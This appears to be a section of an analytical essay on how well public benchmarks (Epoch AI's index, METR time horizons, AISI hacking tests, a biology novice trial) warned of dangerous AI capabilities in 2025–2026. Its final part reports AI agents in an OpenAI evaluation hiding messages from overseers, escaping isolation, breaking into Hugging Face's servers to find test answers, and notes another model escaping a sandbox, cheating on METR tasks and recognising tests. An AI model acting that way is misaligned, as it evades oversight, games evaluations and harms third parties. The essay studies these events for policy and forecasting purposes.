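Epoch AI, whose estimates of training compute appear in earlier sections, also publishes a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. The index estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so models that took different tests can be compared as long as results from other models connect those tests. This solves a problem that *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* describes with ordinary benchmarks: nobody can forecast the scores of a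 model several years away, because tests hard enough for it don't exist yet.

GPT-4 scored about 126 on the index in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, after which the best score rose by about 15 points a year, about 90 per cent faster than before. In September 2026 Epoch AI put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. From GPT-5 to Astra it was about 16 points a year. The rate therefore increased once and then stayed fairly steady, including in 2026.

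The two measures agree better than they seem to. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist Ramez Naam cites a rule of thumb that a five-point rise in the index corresponds to one doubling of METR's 80 per cent horizon. By that rule, 15 points a year means three doublings, or one every four months. Before April 2024 the index was rising by about 8 points a year, which gives a doubling every seven or eight months, close to METR's original figure. The rule comes from models that METR tested, so the agreement is not independent proof, but it makes it less likely that METR's new tasks alone produced the change of speed.

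Extrapolating the index also gave a very good forecast. Adding 15 points a year to GPT-5's score of 150 would have predicted about 166 when Astra came out, one point too low. But hardly anyone could say what a score of 166 would mean. METR's horizon was harder to predict, but an official can at least picture a model that does a day's work.

Some evidence suggests that progress sped up again inside Anthropic, which computes its own index that includes models it has not released. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, and was confident that faster growth in compute did not explain it. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis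 Garicano, who think that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it.

The cause of the speed-up matters for forecasting, because a speed-up produced by AI itself could reinforce itself, whereas one that depends on spending would end when the money ran out. Outsiders cannot determine the cause. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

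### Success half the time

When METR published its figure for Claude Mythos Preview, many people were alarmed. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, replied that a 50 per cent success rate is a low bar and that the main weakness of these systems has always been unreliability (Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*). He pointed out that METR's tasks would still be hard enough if models had to succeed 80 or 95 per cent of the time.

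METR says the trends at 50 and 80 per cent success look much alike, so requiring a higher success rate delays each task length without changing the pace. Its figures for single models follow this pattern less closely. Claude Opus 4.5 set a record at 50 per cent, but its 27 minutes at 80 per cent was about the same as older models' results. A few months later, according to Naam, Mythos reached about four hours at 80 per cent, though METR had revised its tasks in the meantime.

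How much reliability matters depends on the user. Marcus's objection is strong against predictions of mass unemployment, since employers need systems that are nearly always right. It is much weaker against warnings of misuse, because an attacker can often try again after a failure.

Real work has proved harder than METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often coding agents completed its researchers' tasks on their own.

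| Human work needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

For most of this period, the best models had 50 per cent horizons of well over ten hours on METR's tasks, yet within OpenAI they failed at more than half of the jobs that take a person an afternoon. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time only on jobs no longer than about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He also calculates that projections from the public charts overstate these lengths 33-fold at OpenAI and 41-fold at Google.

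But OpenAI's success rates also rose quickly. Fitting METR's kind of curve to the two figures for each month gives a 50 per cent horizon that grows from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October, doubling every five months. The 80 per cent horizon barely moves, from about 13 minutes to 16. A curve fitted to two points is crude, and the 80 per cent values lie well outside the range of the data, but the result fits Naam's finding that the 80 per cent horizon grew far more slowly than forecasts had implied. On real research, then, METR's trend roughly matched how fast models came to manage longer jobs some of the time, but greatly overstated how fast they became dependable.

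The tasks explain part of the gap. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists ways they differ from real work, all of which METR's own paper acknowledges. A program scores every task, no task involves other people or competing agents, resources are rarely tight, and few mistakes have lasting consequences. Witkin also objects that the human times come from a very small and unrepresentative group. METR says its times probably overstate how long an expert would need, because the people it hires know nothing about the project beforehand. Naam mentions estimates that someone familiar with the work could be up to ten times faster.

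A constant error of this kind does limited harm to a forecast. If every measured human time were ten times too long, correcting the error would divide every horizon by ten but leave the doubling time unchanged. Models would reach any given level 3.3 doublings later, which is 13 months at the four-month rate. That is a serious delay for someone planning a budget, but a government could allow for it. An error that grows over time would do more harm, and Naam believes that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening.

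### Capability at what

Marcus also stresses that METR's chart covers only software tasks. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Success rates also vary widely within AI research. At OpenAI, agents succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 per cent of those that involved launching one, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

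A 12-hour horizon does not show whether a model can break into a network or help someone make a pathogen, and a score of 167 on Epoch AI's index shows even less. For a warning, this is a more serious fault than the choice of a 50 per cent success rate. METR's tasks include some from cybersecurity, but the overall horizon mixes them with ordinary programming, so an official would need tests of the dangerous skill itself. Neither METR's chart nor Epoch AI's index marks a level at which a government should act.

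METR's chart comes closest to being a warning that AI might take over AI research and speed it up beyond anyone's control. Software and machine learning tasks are a large part of that research, so long horizons on them are relevant evidence. In its November tests, METR tried to cover the rest of the job, including judgement about what is worth doing. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are a reason to doubt that the software trend describes all of AI research, but they are single measurements, and METR would have to repeat them on later models to show how fast the gap is closing.

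The chart reached people who advise governments. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, describes it as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, the successor to the 2024 assessment whose experts could not agree on how to predict progress. METR's code, data and note that the pace might have doubled were all public, unlike OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4. By mid-2025, officials who followed the chart closely knew that models would probably soon be doing a day's programming. They had a range of possible dates for this, but the chart did not show what else those models would be able to do.

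## Cyber attack and biological weapons: trends in the dangerous capabilities themselves

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking separately from the ordinary programming that dominates METR's time horizon. The nearest equivalent in biology is a set of written tests, but it is much less clear what a model that scores highly on them would enable anyone to do.

### AISI's hacking trend

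AISI uses much the same method as METR, but on self-contained tasks in which models must find and exploit weaknesses in a target system. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes at 80 per cent reliability.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since reasoning models arrived in late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the second estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, so no one model accounts for the acceleration.

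Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends in the spring of 2026. Mythos Preview also exceeded what METR could measure. Six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview succeeded at all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 succeeded at five of them on every attempt. AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

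Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, a little over six months after Sonnet 4.5. A 16-minute horizon that doubled every 8 months would reach about 27 minutes by that date, and one that doubled every 4.7 months would reach about 40 minutes. A model that reliably completes eight-hour tasks far exceeds both projections. The comparison somewhat overstates the surprise, since stronger models than Sonnet 4.5 came out in between and six tasks are too few to establish a horizon, but correcting for these problems seems unlikely to close the gap.

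AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that results stay comparable over the years. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. An attacker with more money could therefore get further than the chart suggests. AISI finds that recent models gain the most from larger token budgets, so the limit may also distort the doubling time and hide some of the acceleration.

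The public had less warning than the government did. AISI published the eight-month figure in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, but it describes the February figure as an internal estimate. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a briefing from the American policy institute IAPS, cites a British government estimate of four months, but the briefing came out after Mythos Preview. Someone who relied on published figures in March 2026 would probably have had only the slower, eight-month figure.

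### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Each of these tasks tests a single skill, whereas an intruder has to carry out many steps in sequence. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network that it estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and that no earlier model had completed it. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6 from February, averaged 16.

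Counting steps gives credit for partial progress, as Schaeffer and colleagues recommended, and this measure was chosen before models could complete an attack. A reader of AISI's earlier results could have seen that the best models were already getting halfway. The average then rose by six steps, while the share of attempts that completed the attack rose from none to three in ten, as expected when every step has to succeed. The step count was a fair sign that complete attacks were close, but it did not show when they would happen.

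Results for Mythos Preview changed within weeks. AISI first tested an early version, which failed at a second simulation, "Cooling Tower". By May it had tested a newer version of the same model, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. An official who had read only the April results would have believed that the model could not yet complete Cooling Tower.

Neither simulated network had anyone defending it, and the models faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, and made no claim about well-defended ones.

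### Epoch AI's hacking index

Epoch AI estimated the jump separately by combining about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index, using a version of the method behind its general capability index. Most of the benchmarks measure exploit development (turning a known weakness into a working attack), and few measure vulnerability discovery (finding the weakness).

Epoch AI corrected some scores. ExploitGym, for example, contains 898 known weaknesses and estimates that only 60 to 70 per cent of them allow the kind of attack the test requires. Epoch AI therefore treated 65 per cent as the maximum score. It reports that any maximum of 50 per cent or more would have given much the same result.

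Scores on the index had followed a straight line since early 2025. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of that line (90 per cent interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

Epoch AI published the index in June, two months after the model. Nobody could have drawn the same chart beforehand, because two of the benchmarks on which Mythos Preview gained most, ExploitGym and ExploitBench, did not exist when Anthropic announced it. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that no public benchmark of exploit development was then hard enough to capture what the model could do. They work at Anthropic, so they have an interest in the model's reputation, but results on an older benchmark support their claim. On Cybench, the set of hacking exercises whose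 2025 scores forecasters had underestimated, Mythos Preview scored 100 per cent on the first attempt, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. Cybench was therefore too easy to measure the model's full ability.

The new tests showed a much larger gap between models. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview completed 157 tasks in the intended way, and Opus 4.6 completed 15. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 real weaknesses in browser software, Mythos Preview reached the highest level of control in 21 cases, and no other model reached that level under the same conditions. Anthropic ran its own models on both benchmarks, though ExploitBench's creators checked the results.

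On a third test, Mythos Preview's result was roughly in line with the earlier trend. Anthropic and its research fellows had been tracking how much simulated money models could steal from flawed smart contracts, which are programs that hold and pay out cryptocurrency. For models before Claude Opus 4.5, the total had doubled every 1.1 months. Cheng and colleagues report that it kept growing exponentially for later models, including Mythos Preview, but doubled every 0.7 months. The latest version of the test uses only 12 contracts, so one contract that holds a lot of money can change the total considerably. Still, Mythos Preview would have surprised an official who followed Epoch AI's benchmarks far more than one who followed this test, and in March neither could have known which was the better guide.

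### The case against alarm

Sceptics argued that Anthropic was exaggerating, because GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and its release had not caused a catastrophe. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported in April that AISI considered GPT-5.5 the world's most capable model on individual hacking tasks. Epoch AI traces much of this disagreement to the two versions of Mythos Preview. The early version was close to GPT-5.5, but Anthropic gave its partners a much stronger one. Both models also scored close to the maximum on several of the benchmarks, so those benchmarks could not show which was better.

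The sceptics have a better case on vulnerability discovery. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first. By Epoch AI's count, the number of serious flaws publicly recorded for 21 notable organisations then rose to 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. The rise does not prove a leap in ability, because Anthropic's scheme also provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model. If many companies suddenly spend far more on looking for flaws, they will find more, even with an older model.

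Two examples support this explanation. The startup AISLE claims that small models anyone can download recognised several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to show off Mythos Preview. The maintainers of curl, one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, found one minor flaw and four false reports in the results of a Mythos Preview search. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding problems than earlier tools.

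Neither example is conclusive. Recognising a flaw in a piece of code is easier than finding it somewhere in a large program. Curl's developers had reportedly already run several AI tools over it, so there may have been little left to find. A fair comparison would give an old model and a new one the same unexamined software and the same budget, but Epoch AI knew of no suitable public test. It concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in developing attacks. It also concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new model's advantage there probably lay in fewer false reports and better judgement of which flaws were serious. That advantage may matter a good deal in practice, because people have to check each report.

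According to Digital Watch, Mythos Preview's hacking skills came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy, and Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to have them. An intelligence analyst watching for signs that a company was building a hacking system would therefore have found none. This partly helps people who rely on public trends, because general progress is also evidence of progress in hacking. But Epoch AI's general index did not indicate how far hacking would outpace other abilities, and an official would have needed the hacking tests to find out.

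### A test that AISI expected to last

After April, AISI built harder simulations. It spent five months on one called Zero Energy, which copies the network of a fictional research company. A security firm helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on computer security, reviewed its design. Unlike The Last Ones, it follows many recommended security practices and contains no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

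Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the simulation "to hold for a lot longer". Metro Libre's *Dos modelos de OpenAI superan exigente prueba de seguridad informática* reports that the British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, said nobody had originally expected a model to pass until the following year, which could mean an error of only a few weeks or months. Cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian report on AISI's announcement, gives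 stronger evidence, stating that hacking skill had exceeded the institute's forecasts throughout 2026 even though it kept revising them upwards. AISI tests models before their release and has years of its own data, so if it cannot predict when the next advance will come, a reader of published charts is unlikely to do better.

The result has serious limits, most of which AISI lists itself. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. The network had automatic protection but no security staff, real users or cloud services. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. On the other hand, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling",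 and a larger budget or a skilled human partner might have improved them.

### Whether defenders had enough time

A defender who had somehow drawn Epoch AI's trend line in advance would have expected a model like Mythos Preview in about November 2026. It came in April, so a plan based on the trend would have been about seven months late.

Warning of the general danger had come much earlier. No model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking tasks before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 per cent of them. Anyone who followed these tests had about a year to see that expert skills were within reach. They had much less warning of how fast models were improving, because AISI published its estimate of an eight-month doubling time only about four months before Mythos Preview appeared, and that estimate understated the speed.

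Anthropic's decision to restrict the model gave organisations some more time. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models of similar ability to be widely available within 6 to 12 months, or between November 2026 and May 2027. Most organisations could therefore expect at least seven months after the April announcement before ordinary criminals could use such a model. This estimate covers only wide availability, and some attackers used AI sooner. By early December the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British ministry had all recently suffered attacks that used AI, according to The Jakarta Post, which does not name the models.

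Large companies with early access could do a great deal in seven months. One of them, Palo Alto Networks, said AI models had done the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks. But after a flaw is found, someone has to write the repair and every user has to install it. The IAPS briefing warned that repairs might not keep pace with discoveries.

For everyone else it was not enough. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thought it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own, given the security practices his agency commonly sees. In NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), he called on all organisations to reconsider their risks, treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and fix flaws within hours. AISI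 estimates that models anyone can download are four to six months behind the best ones, so Haigh expected them to match GPT-6 Astra during 2027.

Extra time by itself might not have helped these organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Haigh admitted only the urgency of his advice was new. Companies had known for years that they should install updates, protect administrators' accounts and keep backups, but many had not done so. Similarly, the commanders in Hawaii did not act on a general warning while they waited for a more precise one.

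### OpenAI's definition of critical

None of these trends shows where the danger begins. The closest substitutes are thresholds that companies have written for themselves. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, sets a "High" threshold for cybersecurity and a "Critical" one above it. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, important real-world systems and turn them into working attacks, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

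In August 2026, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the model was Critical. No earlier model had rated above High. OpenAI later confirmed the Critical rating and gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same one.

The definition concerns dangerous acts, so it is much more useful than a benchmark score for deciding what to do. But it contains no number, so nobody could have extrapolated a trend to predict when a model would reach the Critical level. People can also disagree about what "hardened" means. Irregular, an outside testing company, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. AISI judged that its own results supported the Critical rating. Both may be right, since Zero Energy was well built but had no people guarding it. Even so, two competent evaluators gave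 officials different impressions of whether the same model had reached the Critical level.

### Precautions in biology

Developers reached their thresholds for biology earlier and on weaker evidence. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. Its policy at the time required them once a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical education to make or obtain biological and similar weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but the model's knowledge had improved so much that the company could no longer clearly rule it out. In July OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent, also without definite evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

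The worrying evidence about biological weapons came largely from tests of knowledge. By 2025, leading models outscored human experts on benchmarks about planning and troubleshooting experiments. These benchmarks do not measure whether a beginner could carry out a model's instructions in a laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They had eight weeks to attempt five laboratory tasks that stand in for the work of building a virus. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous questions switched off. The judges did not know which group each participant was in.

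The main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Subject experts and superforecasters had predicted the result beforehand.

| Measure | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the three core tasks | 27% | 12% |
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task alone | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The forecasters had expected AI to more than double the success rate. Instead, the group with AI did very slightly worse, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Forecasts of mathematics scores had been too low, but those were predictions of what a model could do by itself, not of what inexperienced people could do with its help.

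The models may have helped so little partly because they frequently gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, and novices often lack the knowledge to notice. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show careful handling. Between the second and eighth weeks, the people with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

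### What the trial can rule out

The models may still have helped. So few people in either group finished that the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of showing it. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all the tasks after the fact. They estimated that a novice with AI was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a somewhat lower chance of success with AI and an increase large enough to worry most governments.

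The group with AI also got further. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with AI had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Some of these people might have finished if they had had more than eight weeks. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. It also tested beginners, so it shows little about what a trained biologist could gain from AI. Hong and colleagues advise against using the trial as an estimate of the worst case.

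AISI's own research suggests that AI helps more. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone. Both results can be true, because a person can write a workable plan and still fail to carry it out. Which result matters more depends on whether would-be attackers fail mostly at planning or at lab work, and neither study shows which.

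### False alarms and missed ones

Suppose that a test score rises by v points a year, and that a model becomes dangerous at some score D that nobody knows. An official decides to raise the alarm at a score of A. The alarm then comes

(D − A) / v

years before the danger. A negative result means that it comes too late. If the score rises by 10 points a year and the danger could begin anywhere from 60 to 90, an official who picks 75 may be a year and a half early or a year and a half late. A perfect forecast of the score would not reduce this error at all. Only evidence about D would, and it has to come from studies of what people can do with the model.

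For a time horizon that doubles at a steady rate, the corresponding formula is

log₂(D / A) × doubling time

Suppose officials cannot agree whether hacking becomes dangerous when models can do one-hour tasks or twelve-hour tasks. The two thresholds are 3.6 doublings apart, which is 29 months at AISI's first estimate of 8 months per doubling, but only 17 months at 4.7 months per doubling. The exact threshold matters less when a skill improves very fast, because models soon pass every level that anyone has proposed. AISI's tests also resemble the harm itself. A model that takes over a simulated network has done much of what an attacker would want it to do on a real one, and a computer can check whether it succeeded.

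A knowledge test in biology gives much less assurance on both points. A model might approach a perfect score without making a novice any more capable in the laboratory, in which case an alarm set at any score would be false. An official who relied on the test could also miss a real danger. Hong and colleagues mention specialised biology models and tools that automate laboratory work, and either could help an attacker while chatbots' scores on the test stayed the same.

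Participants in the trial could use Claude Opus 4, the model that had prompted Anthropic's precaution a month or so earlier. On the main measure, the evidence from that summer makes the alarm look premature, though it does not prove it false. Anthropic may still have been right to raise it. A precaution is worth taking when the harm it guards against, multiplied by the probability of that harm, is greater than the harm the precaution does. If an epidemic would be a thousand times as harmful as a year of safeguards, a chance of more than one in a thousand is enough. However, safeguards can also block legitimate researchers, and governments may take less notice of a company's next alarm if it has already raised several without visible cause.

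Better evidence about the threshold takes time to collect. Hong and colleagues' trial ended on 22 August 2025, and they published the results on 18 February 2026. By AISI's February estimate, the length of hacking task that models could complete more than doubled between those dates. Hong and colleagues also note that there is no agreement on how much help to a novice counts as meaningful, so even a larger trial would leave officials with a decision to make.

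## Unreleased models and the Hugging Face intrusion: what the public trends left out

METR, AISI and Epoch AI can chart a model only after its developer releases it or lets them test it. Developers use their best models internally before that, and some models never leave the company. A public trend can therefore be accurate about every model it includes and still lag behind the most capable models that exist.

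### Mythos Preview before its announcement

Claude Mythos Preview is one example of the lag. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable. For the first time, the company spent 24 hours checking a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since internal use began |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic gives its staff an early version | 0 |
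| 26 March | Fortune reports the model's existence after a leak | 30 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model | 42 |
| By 14 April | AISI publishes its first results | 49 |

The date for AISI's results comes from Willison (2026), who linked to them that day. METR's figure followed in May and Epoch AI's hacking index in June.

The public first heard of the model because Anthropic had accidentally left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could search them, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*. In a draft announcement among them, the company described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and predicted a wave of models that could exploit flaws faster than defenders could respond. That is a good strategic warning, but it reached the public twelve days early only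 because someone had misconfigured a publishing system. In late March, an analyst could have learned more from it than from any published trend in hacking scores.

The six-week lag mattered because Mythos Preview was well above the trend, so nobody could have filled in the missing point by extending the line. If hacking skill had kept doubling every 4.7 months, the rate AISI estimated in February, a chart six weeks out of date would have understated the longest task a model could do by only a little under a fifth.

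Anthropic could see more than outsiders could, because its own version of Epoch AI's capability index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To check whether the pace of progress has changed, the company fits one straight line to its earlier models and another to its later ones, then divides the later slope by the earlier. With Mythos Preview included, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the second line began. The range is wide partly because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the new model well. Outsiders learned of this acceleration only on 7 April, and they cannot reproduce the calculation without the internal benchmarks.

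Outsiders also cannot check what caused the faster progress. In April Anthropic attributed it to advances by its human researchers, whom it had interviewed, but withheld the details as "research-sensitive". METR later credited most of the speed-up to AI, but its assessment covers a different period, so both accounts may be right.

Scores can also mislead because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, note that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29 per cent of the transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests.

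By November the gap had apparently widened. The Brazilian magazine Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relays an Axios report based on more than two dozen people who knew of discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Employees said that both companies had unreleased models that were better than anything on the market at mathematics, science and AI research, and harder to control. In one public example, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, produced with the help of a research version of Claude. The communities behind the Lean proof checker and its library Mathlib said they had verified it.

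Employees also told Axios that the companies might never release some of these models. If that happens, the public charts could level off while the best models keep improving. An official who relied on the charts would then conclude that progress had slowed.

Two laws close part of this gap, mostly for officials. California's 2025 act requires developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model. Large developers must also send the state's emergency office summaries of their risk assessments for models they use only internally, but the summaries are exempt from public-records requests. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will cross the 10²⁵ threshold. Neither law requires developers to publish training compute, so outsiders still have to estimate it.

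### The intrusion of July 2026

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, meaning copies of a model that use software tools to work through a task on their own. During testing on ExploitGym, one of the hacking benchmarks in Epoch AI's index, the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI had meant most of the agents to work separately and without internet access. Instead, they left messages for one another in a shared software store, found ways onto the internet and searched for the answers to their tests. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded some private code. They also broke into part of OpenAI's own network. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered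 its public models or datasets.

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first message for others |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices the messages and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff let the evaluation continue |
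| 4–8 July | The software store fails, and OpenAI repairs and rebuilds it |
| 11 July | The agents get into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | A second alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

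Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack from start to finish, but that the company did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI found out almost by accident, when it contacted Hugging Face to have some credentials cancelled and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them (Willison, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026).

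The Hugging Face intrusion involved two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model of similar size that OpenAI had never planned to release. The internal model did most of the damage and was on no public chart. But the incident did not depend on a secret leap in ability, since GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced one of the attacks.

### A warning of the capability but not of the event

The public had plenty of notice that AI systems could soon carry out attacks like this. In April, AISI's simulations showed that a model could take over a small, weakly defended network. In May, Google said it had stopped the first known case of criminals using AI to find and exploit a previously unknown flaw, according to Semafor's *'The new era is here'*. On 22 June, 19 days before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers, the Five Eyes intelligence agencies (those of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia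 and New Zealand) jointly warned that models capable of serious hacking would soon be widely available. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, according to The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots*.

The agencies' warning met the standard for strategic warning, because they named the kind of danger and were right that there was little time. Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting. When OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that it was responsible, it cited AISI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol and concluded that such skills also work on real systems.

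The agencies had warned of criminals and hostile states using AI, but nobody had told the AI agents in this intrusion to attack Hugging Face. The published trends measure what a model can do when asked, so they don't show what the agents would do without being asked, which the intrusion also depended on.

There was some public evidence about that too. In April, Verma and Tkeshelashvili had drawn attention to an early version of Mythos Preview that escaped from a restricted environment and then posted about its success on public websites. In June, METR could not settle on a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. An analyst who combined these findings with AISI's results could have reasoned that a model that is good at hacking and prone to cheating might hack its way to a test's answers. That would have been the right kind of strategic warning, but the prominent warnings that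 summer were about attackers.

Even such an analyst could not have said when the attack would happen or who the target would be, because that depended on conditions inside OpenAI. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it had given supposedly isolated agents access to the same software store. The benchmark, ExploitGym, also contributed. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have no solution, and these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages. Many agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found it, and the attack did not improve their scores.

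OpenAI had the evidence for a tactical warning but did not connect it. The team that noticed the messages in May did not make clear to the people who handled the July outage why the messages mattered. Those people repaired the software store without realising that this also wiped the agents' message board, and the agents soon built another. In Dahl's terms, there was precise intelligence, but it did not reach a commander who was ready to act on it. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signs "could have triggered an earlier response".

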